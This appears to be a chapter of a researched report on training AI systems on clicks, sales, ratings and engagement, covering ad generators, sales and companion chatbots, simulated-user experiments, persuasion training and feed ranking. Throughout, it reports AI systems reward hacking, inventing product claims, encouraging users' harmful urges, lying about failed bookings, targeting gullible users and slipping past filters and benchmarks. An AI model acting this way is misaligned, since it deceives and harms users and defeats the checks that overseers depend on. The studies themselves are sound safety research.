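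1. Meta collected ads for which an advertiser had written several texts by hand and kept everything else the same, including the image and the target audience. The researchers paired up the texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. This produced about 7 million pairs, and every text in them had at least 2,000 views.
2. They trained a reward model to give winners higher scores than losers. On pairs it had not seen, it picked the winner about 57% of the time.
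3. AdLlama wrote new versions of ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring versions more likely.

The last step maximised this quantity:

reward model's score − β × drift from the starting model − α × length

The β term is the usual drift penalty, and the α term is a length penalty, added because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. Even with both penalties, the scores kept rising after the text had started to become irrelevant or repetitive. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model and some human judgements to choose a version from before the text got worse.

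### The results of the trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one of the two models. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (p = 0.0296). They rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

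In both groups, advertisers chose which suggestions to run, and Meta's delivery system determined which of those were shown most. The 6.7% therefore measures what training on results adds when ads are already being selected by results.

Some of the gain may still come from giving the delivery system more texts to choose from. Advertisers with AdLlama ran 19.9 text variations on average, compared with 16.8 in the control group, although they created about the same number of ads. The extra variations could raise click-through rates even if AdLlama's texts were no better on average.

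The 6.7% estimate could also understate how much better AdLlama's own texts were, because it is an average over all advertisers in the trial, including any who never used the model. Advertisers were free to ignore the suggestions, and only about 26% had created an ad with AI-written text in the months before the trial.

### How a weak scorer can help

Chance variation in clicks limits how often any scorer can match the recorded results, so a reward model's 57% accuracy is better than it sounds. A text with a 3% click-through rate gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 views, and chance alone typically moves that number by about eight. If one text is truly 10% better than another and each has 2,000 views, the worse one still gets more clicks about 29% of the time. A perfect scorer would therefore agree with only 71% of the recorded results.

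If scores and click-through rates follow bell curves, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. By the formula for choosing among drafts, picking the highest-scoring of 12 texts then gains about 0.36 standard deviations. If the click-through rates of an ad's versions have a standard deviation of 10% of the average, that is a gain of about 3.5%, which is too small for one shop to notice but valuable to a company that can apply it to millions of ads. Reinforcement learning also averages over many scored texts, so the scorer's random mistakes largely cancel out, while any feature it consistently scores higher becomes more common.

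Meta could afford this approach because its feedback was nearly free. The 5.5 million ad texts it used in the reinforcement learning stage had at least 2,000 views each, or at least 11 billion in total. In the 2025 UK experiments, the researchers had to pay a participant for every conversation they used to train their reward model.

### Clicks and purchases

Most advertisers care more about sales than clicks. Jiang and colleagues used click-through rate as a proxy for conversion rate because purchases are so rare that data on them are much noisier. If one in fifty people who click then buys, 2,000 views produce 60 clicks but only about one purchase. Measuring purchases as precisely as clicks would take about 100,000 views per text.

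Purchases can also come late. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and retrains every month on the previous month's results. It has to wait 30 days for each person's conversion result, and only about 1.5% of its 16.5 million records were positive.

A click also doesn't show whether someone believed the ad or later felt misled. An ad for a sofa that leaves out a large delivery charge might get more clicks than an honest one. The AdLlama trial would not have revealed this problem, because it measured only clicks, views, and how many ads and variations people created. The trial is good evidence that outcome feedback can increase the response a system is trained on, but it provides little evidence about manipulation.

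### Training on a model's own results

AdLlama learned from a single batch of old ads written by people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a system which also learned from the performance of its own ads could adapt to new trends, or discover them.

Chen, Ren and colleagues' *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a system built by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. A model writes several titles for a product, and the platform shows them to shoppers alongside a title written by a person. Titles that get a higher click-through rate than the human-written title become preferred examples in the next stage of training.

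In the first attempt, the model trained on 50,000 such pairs wrote titles that beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues attributed this to noise, because most products had few views. A model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500 views.

They responded by running every comparison twice in parallel and giving half as much weight to results that did not repeat. They also gave more weight to larger improvements, and made the drafts more varied by having the model imitate different successful titles. The resulting system's titles had a click-through rate 1.11% higher than human-written ones. Because the comparison is with human-written titles, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

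In *INTERACTOR*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a later system at Baidu, the Chinese search company, that trains a model to write ad descriptions. It uses a click predictor that is updated daily with new user logs. The reward combines predicted clicks with two checks, one for useful knowledge and one for whether the claims match the advertiser's web page. The model uses comments from these checks to revise its draft.

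In a live test with over 60 million ad views, this system increased ad revenue by 0.74% (95% CI 0.13% to 1.40%). The model it replaced had already been trained on predicted clicks, so the increase probably comes mostly from the revisions.

Another of their comparisons tests the value of feedback more directly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with detailed instructions and examples but no training on Baidu's clicks, wrote descriptions with a predicted click-through rate of 7.1%, compared with 12.4% for the trained model. This suggests that feedback from a platform's own users could improve even a frontier model's descriptions a lot. But the predictions came from another click predictor built in the same way as the one used in training, which gave the trained model an advantage, and no users saw Gemini's descriptions in this test.

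The drafts also show some pressure towards false claims. Wei and colleagues explain that early drafts may contain attractive but unsupported claims. The final revision raised the share of descriptions that matched the advertiser's page from 79.8% to 87.2%, while the predicted click-through rate barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.4%. In one example, the model promised free shipping on an electric piano, which the advertiser had not offered, and removed the promise after the check flagged it.

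### Training on predicted sales

The loss was much larger in another Baidu project, Wang, Luo and colleagues' *RELATE* (2026), which rewarded predicted conversions. A second model estimated how likely each ad was to lead to a click and then a conversion. Every draft therefore gets a score, which partly avoids the problem of sparse data. In live use, the system produced 9.19% more conversions per view than an older model. A model trained only to imitate ads, including some with many clicks, had already achieved a 5.25% gain, so reinforcement learning seems to have added a little under 4%.

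Wang and colleagues added the rewards one at a time to see what each contributed, and compared the models after 150 training steps. The quality score in the table covers correctness, relevance and compliance, including whether an ad makes exaggerated or misleading claims.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
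| Also predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Also variety of wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Also quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |

Ad quality fell sharply when the model trained on predicted conversions without a reward for quality. Adding that reward restored quality but lost much of the predicted gain in conversions. A final version, which penalised specific words and phrases instead of whole ads, did slightly better on both measures, with a predicted conversion rate of 0.203% and a quality score of 0.939.

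These figures don't prove that misleading ads sell better. The conversion rates are predictions from the same model that supplied the reward, so some of the rise to 0.450% could be reward hacking that would not have produced sales. The quality score also doesn't distinguish false claims from irrelevant ones.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a larger benefit from sales data. The paper describes a sales chatbot called Javo, trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Javo first learned to imitate the sellers, then learned from 190,000 pairs of replies to prefer those that came before progress, such as a booking, over those that came before the customer stalled or left. The trial randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to Javo, a chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools, or no chatbot. Some sites also had human sales staff. Among visitors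 who wrote to a chatbot, conversions were 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2 (95% CI 16.9% to 26.3%).

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, did not register the study in advance, and had no independent statistical review. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Javo earned 10.0% more revenue per visitor than no chatbot but 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, which implies that adding the GPT-5.2 chatbot reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%.

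Even if the result is right, much of Javo's advantage may come from imitating sellers. On a test with simulated customers, the untrained model scored 5.73 out of 10, the model trained only to imitate sellers scored 6.51, and the finished Javo scored 7.01.

Tannenbaum also trained Javo on examples of following rules, such as not inventing discounts. In the live trial, auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, compared with 0.56% for GPT-5.2. A version trained without the rule-following examples scored slightly higher with simulated customers, at 7.13, but its success rate on a store-policy test fell from 73% to 58%. As at Baidu, training only for sales made the model less reliable, and the developer had to correct this with separate training.

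### Companions and social chatbots

Companion apps have a stronger reason than shops to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial on Chai, an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. At each turn, GPT-J, a model far weaker than today's, generated four replies and a small reward model selected the one to show, much as in the 2025 persuasion experiments. The researchers did not retrain GPT-J on user behaviour.

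The reward model learned from users' ordinary behavior, namely whether they wrote back and whether they pressed a button to get a different reply. Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to one of three reward models or to none, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
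| The user keeps the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. They are relative changes, so a 30.3% increase could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10.

The signal that increased conversation length the most helped retention the least, so a company that judged its chatbot by conversation length would have picked the wrong reward model for keeping its users. Both signals came from single replies, but using them to choose replies changed users' behaviour a month later. A system can therefore affect long-term behaviour without training on it directly.

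In shorter tests, each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the trend had not flattened at 24 million examples. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. The paper is an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of some numbers, and it does not measure whether the people who stayed were happier or more dependent on the app.

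Meta has since trained its general assistant on a signal of approval, the heart reaction. In Han, Chen and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions on live users. Giving the heart reward a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%.

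The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Han and colleagues found that too much training on heart reactions led the model to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often use a heart to end a conversation. The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, which users rarely reward.

A second Meta team decided that such signals were too easy to exploit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to flatter. They predicted whether users would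 give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples.

In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much those users engaged. Some versions also added image generation, so not all of these gains came from feedback on text.

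Fresh data mattered here too. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations increased the amount of engagement by 10.6% compared with prompts from older versions' conversations. The reward models also became outdated quickly. On new batches of live conversations with annotators, they often picked the preferred reply only 50% to 55% of the time until they had trained on similar data.

Version 12 was the one failure. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred its replies over the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had also started to overuse emojis. In response, Nie and colleagues aimed to keep the preference rate below 65% in later versions.

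The live test detected this case of reward hacking because the hacking made people use the product less. A chatbot that manipulated people into talking longer could pass the same test with a better score.

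## Training experiments with simulated audiences

Researchers have used language models to play users, customers and voters, because a company could not ethically experiment on its customers to find out whether their ratings teach a chatbot to harm them. With simulated people, researchers can reward a chatbot in any way they like and read everything it learns to write, but no real person reacts to the chatbot during training.

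### Learning from simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeated a short cycle:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice.
2. A language model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In three of the four settings, this was the original version of the same Llama model.
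3. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single answers marked good or bad, made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The retrained chatbot then started the next round.

The researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. They then examined the highest-rated version, because a company would probably release that one.

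| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or drug use | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Good news about the booking, although the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see this | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
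| Advice on a risky choice | Getting the user to go ahead, because the simulation gave those who did a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more of them. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

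Harmful replies could first appear in training only through random variation in what the chatbot wrote, so the safety-trained model must sometimes have produced at least mild versions of them. This fits the theory that reward mostly strengthens what a model can already do.

The experiments show that if users reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, a few rounds of fairly simple training can overcome the model's safety training. Williams and colleagues say this was their aim. The experiments can't show how many real users would thank a chatbot for such replies, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky choices to reliably lead to better ratings.

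Simulated users are less unusual in some settings than in others. In the booking setting, they only have to be unable to see a hidden error, which is true of almost anyone who books through a chatbot. However, the simulation ended before the trip to the airport, where a real customer would discover the lie.

The simulated ratings were also far more common than real ones, because every conversation received a score. When Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, only about 0.1% of messages had one. If 2% of users were gameable and rated messages that rarely, only one message in 50,000 would have a rating from a gameable user, so even a popular chatbot would learn from these users more slowly than the chatbot in the simulation did.

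The researchers also tried rewarding the chatbot over as many as ten steps of a conversation. In theory, longer horizons can make manipulation worse, but the researchers saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. This is weak evidence against the theory because training was very unstable at that length.

### Finding the users who reward harm

At first, every simulated user was gameable. Williams and colleagues thought this was least realistic in the therapy-style setting, where many real people would prefer an honest answer, so they repeated that experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. The chatbot saw notes about each user, like the memory some commercial chatbots keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

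Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give ordinary advice to the rest, as the average-reward calculation predicts.

The chatbot also learned to target gameable users when the notes didn't say who was gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gameable users when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.

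In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The replies therefore helped it apply what it had learned from ratings, but it also mistakenly harmed users who would never have rewarded the behaviour.

Paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users give their ratings after a conversation that may have revealed a great deal about them.

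### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One sycophancy benchmark checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. The other checks whether it gives a poem, argument or maths solution more praise after the user says they like it. Many of the scores barely changed, even for models trained only with gameable users. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users did not differ from the original model.

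The quiz does not trigger the chatbot's targeting because it contains no notes about the user and no questions such as whether to start gambling again. The harmful behaviour also appeared outside the situations used for training, so narrow training does not explain its absence from the quiz. For example, a model trained on risky choices also lied consistently about bookings.

The researchers had more success when they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to evaluate conversations like those used in training. It detected encouragement of drug use and agreement with extreme politics, but often missed the subtler nudges in the booking and advice settings. Only the developer can run this check properly, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

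Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. The researchers had a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning privately before each reply. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. With one man trying to stay off methamphetamine, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, although its training had never rewarded return visits. Some of these explanations could be invented, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and the instructions in this test pressed the model to keep explaining its motives.

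### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting fell only slightly. But the trained models scored better on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests could conclude that the problem was under control.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions:

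- a general instruction to identify harm
- a set of written principles
- a five-point harm scale with a low threshold for removal
- a version that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter's input included the failed booking, and the researchers had specifically instructed it to treat hiding errors as deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through.

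In the therapy-style setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that passed. Such a filter doesn't change the users' ratings, so training still rewards any manipulation that raises ratings and that the filter doesn't recognise.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

The simulated users in these experiments were instructed to like harmful replies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave their simulated people no such instructions and asked them only which product they would buy, which candidate they would vote for or which post they would like.

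Researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different characters. The characters came from a collection of dialogue profiles, and the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

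El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Their text feedback method also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. Both methods count as training on results, and a training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

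| Task | Reported gain | Reported increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% in sales | 14.0% in deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% in vote share | 22.3% in disinformation, 12.5% in populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% in engagement | 188.6% in disinformation, 16.3% in encouragement of harmful behaviour |

These gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained and untrained models compete for the same audience. A 6.3% gain in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of the choices, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

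The first two rows also combine results from different models or training methods. The sales gain comes from a Llama model whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from another version of Llama, which gained 5.9 points. In the elections row, the gain comes from Llama and the increases in harmful content come from Qwen. Only the social media row reports results from a single model.

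OpenAI's GPT-4o classified texts as harmful or not by answering a yes-or-no question for each type of harm. It counted a text as disinformation if the text introduced any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. This rule caught a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78, but it would also flag a true statistic that the model that wrote the text remembered from elsewhere. GPT-4o checked for populism by looking for phrases such as "fight for the people", which are not necessarily deceptive. People who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's classifications mostly agreed with them, though it missed some encouragement of harmful behaviour.

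Some of the large percentage increases start from very low rates. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o's results for the untrained model varied by more than that when El and Zou repeated the check. The 188.6% increase is more convincing, because posts with unsupported numbers rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024.

The pattern also depended on the model and the audience. Llama's social media posts attracted more likes after training with text feedback, but the rate of unsupported numbers in them fell by 28.9%. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. The trained models improved about as much as before or more, and misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. But average disinformation in the election task did not change,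 and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Deception does not seem to be the main reason the trained models won. Even if every flagged pitch from the second Llama model had won only because of a false claim, those pitches would explain less than half of its 5.9-point gain. The 2025 UK experiments suggested the same conclusion.

Simulated customers may be too forgiving of false claims, because they see the two pitches but not the facts behind them. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer could read the reviews, or return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented details in ways that their simulated audience could not.

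When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Feedback without retraining

A model can also learn from engagement figures without its parameters changing. Suppose the car-charge group gives its chatbot the ten posts it wrote last week, with the number of likes each received, and asks for a better one. The model can copy whatever the most popular posts had in common. If the popular posts were the angriest, the next one may be even angrier, and repeating the process could make the posts steadily more hostile.

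Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, because the model exploits a flawed measure of success using only the text it is given. No training takes place, so neither filtering the training data nor banning fine-tuning on political content can prevent it. The operator can stop it by removing the figures from the model's instructions, which would not stop a behavior learned in training.

### Can simulated people replace real ones?

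An experiment can show that manipulation is possible even if its simulated users resemble only some real users. The simulation has to be much more realistic if a developer wants to use it to train a persuader, because the messages that work on simulated people also have to work on real ones.

The best evidence that gains from training on a simulated audience can carry over to real people comes from El and Zou. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience (55.9%).

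The 925 choices came from only 38 people and 49 products, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. Choosing between two descriptions is also a much smaller step than changing a political opinion. The test did not compare the model with one trained on real customers' choices, and a developer would need that comparison before giving up on human data.

Conversations are harder to simulate. The naive persuader in the tests by Moore and colleagues only repeated that a statement was true, or that it was false. This repetition changed the ordinary simulated listener's belief by about 8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the repetition moved the listener by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one.

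In a ranking with five leading models, the repetitive persuader came second with the ordinary simulated listener and first with a listener whose instructions included a map of how its beliefs were connected. A model trained against either listener might learn to repeat itself instead of arguing.

The belief-network simulator avoided some obvious mistakes. The repetitive persuader came last with it, and it reduced the imbalance in ordinary simulators, which were often much easier to persuade for a statement than against it. But it hardly improved predictions of how particular people would react. On the one topic where Moore and colleagues could test this, the average error was 0.143 for the belief network and 0.145 for the ordinary simulator, on a scale from 0 to 1.

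Measured persuasion can depend more on the choice of simulated listener than on training. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, before reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model moved a Llama listener by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale over three rounds of conversation, and a Mistral listener by 1.34. Reinforcement learning against the Llama listener raised these figures to 0.38 and 1.67.

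The same study recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the listener's changes of opinion in 149 transcripts looked reasonable. Simulations by Pohl and colleagues showed that reactions that look reasonable may not be accurate.

#### Training on a variety of listeners

If no single simulator is accurate, a developer could train a persuader on many different ones so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of any of them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried this using evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Their simulated courts followed mathematical rules for changing a belief, including this one:

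new belief in guilt ∝ (old belief in guilt)^α × (probability of the evidence if guilty)^β

The same formula applies to innocence, and the two results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If α and β are both 1, the court follows the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose it starts undecided and hears testimony that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent. Its belief in guilt rises to 90%. If β is 0.5, the court underreacts to evidence and reaches only 75%. Other values produce courts that overreact to evidence or cling to their first impressions.

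Small models trained against different kinds of court changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against courts with the ordinary rules. The advantage remained when the listener was GPT-5-mini. This suggests that training against varied courts helps a persuader adapt to an unfamiliar listener, but GPT-5-mini is also a language model, and real jurors may not follow any of these rules.

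#### Rewards from a listener's beliefs

Simulated listeners can also provide feedback that real people can't. A developer can pause a simulated conversation after every message, measure what the listener believes, and resume without the measurement affecting the conversation. Asking a person the same questions repeatedly might annoy them or change their answers.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used this to train a model with 4 billion parameters. The simulated listeners had hidden reasons for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. After each exchange, the researchers made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions:

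- Did the persuader understand its worries?
- Was the persuader persuasive?
- Had it become more open to the proposal?

They read the probabilities that the listener gave to "yes" and "no" and calculated:

belief = average of (probability of yes − probability of no)

reward for a message = (belief after the message − belief before it) / 2

A message that moves the listener's belief from −0.2 to +0.4 earns a reward of 0.3. The persuader can therefore learn which messages helped, even in a conversation that ended in refusal. This addresses the main weakness of training on a single rating at the end of the conversation, which is that nobody knows which messages earned the rating.

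Liu and colleagues compared several rewards in 120 new scenarios. In one, a hospital manager has to convince a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol that he helped develop.

| What the training rewarded | Listeners who fully accepted the proposal |
|---|---|
| Changes in belief only | 19.2% |
| The final decision | 24.2% |
| The final decision and another model's score for strategy | 35.8% |
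| All three | 52.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same instructions but no such training, reached 25.8%. The trained model also did better than the untrained models with two listeners it had not trained with. Its success rate was 45% when the listener was Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75% when it was GPT-5.6 Luna.

When the researchers doubled the weight on changes in belief in the persuader's reward, full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%. The listeners became just as receptive, but the persuader was less likely to get them to agree to anything. The researchers trained only one model at each weight, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

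The successful persuader asked about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment. All the models' instructions recommended asking questions first, but this one learned in training to follow up more effectively. The approach suits these listeners because their instructions were to keep objecting until the persuader had dealt with each concern.

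It may work less well on real people, since neither motivational interviewing nor deep canvassing did better than plain argument in the human trials. Human listeners also seemed to respond to the number of facts, which the simulated listeners had no specific instruction to reward.

The three questions also leave out most of what distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. A listener who feels understood and more open may have heard good arguments or invented ones, and a simulated listener can't look anything up. Liu and colleagues suggest also asking whether the listener feels pressured, and penalising the persuader when the answer is yes. This could discourage bullying but would not detect a lie that the listener believed. The researchers have not yet tested the persuader on people.

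## Studies of feeds ranked by engagement

The systems that rank social media feeds have learned from real people's reactions for years, on a far larger scale than any persuasion trial. They are at the opposite extreme from a chatbot that writes one leaflet about the car charge and gets no feedback on its effect. The chatbot can influence people only through what it writes, while any influence a ranking system adds comes from choosing among other people's posts based on how users respond.

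Critics make three claims about feeds ranked by engagement: the ranking amplifies certain content, such as angry posts; this content changes people; and the systems learn to change people so that they become easier to engage. Researchers have direct evidence of amplification, but experiments on attitudes conflict, and the evidence that a system can learn to change its users comes from simulation.

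### One ranking cycle

As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement in April 2023. They included replying, retweeting, watching a video, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A typical ranking cycle has five steps:

1. The system gathers posts it could show, from accounts the user follows and often from strangers.
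2. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to respond in each way.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts with the highest totals first.
5. It records what the user does, and these records help to train the next version of the model.

The total for each post is:

score = weight₁ × P(like) + weight₂ × P(reply) + weight₃ × P(watches the video) + …

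The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a user has a 6% chance of liking a post with the new bus timetable and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For an angry post about the car charge, the chances are 2% and 3%. If a reply counts the same as a like, the timetable scores 0.065 and the angry post 0.05, so the timetable ranks first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the scores are 0.11 and 0.32, so the angry post ranks first. The company may have chosen that weight only because it wanted more conversation.

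The model that ranks a feed by engagement is trained on results, like the reward model that chose replies in the 2025 UK experiments. But the feed's model predicts engagement rather than a change of belief, and it can learn a user's habits from thousands of earlier responses.

### What the ranking amplifies

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the US. They used a browser extension to collect the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The most recent tweets are what people would see based only on their choice of accounts, so comparing the two sets isolates what the ranking adds.

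| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 standard deviations |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these | +0.06 |
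| Wanting to see political tweets like these | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets showed a similar pattern.

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking fit users' behavior better than their stated preferences, at least for politics. People may also understate their taste for arguments, since few will admit it to a researcher.

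#### Ranking by what users say they want

The researchers also simulated a feed ranked by stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, less partisanship and more happiness than those in Twitter's feed.

The feed ranked by what users said they wanted was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. Asking people what they want could therefore make their feeds more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided.

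Nobody used either of these feeds, and half the available tweets came from the engagement ranking. A platform could choose from millions of posts and might find more civil ones from the other side.

#### A ranking that researchers built themselves

Outsiders can't tell exactly which part of Twitter's system produced the anger. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem because the researchers built the ranking systems themselves on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed posts in chronological order, and one reduced the reach of toxic posts and of people who post extremely often.

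Before the election, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed, and afterwards it contained nearly 80% more. After the election, users of the feed that limited extreme posters enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

Most of the engagement that rewards toxic posts seems to come from a few people. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. Looking at the average user would therefore largely miss the source of the reward, as it would miss the gameable users in simulated chatbot training.

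#### Differences between platforms

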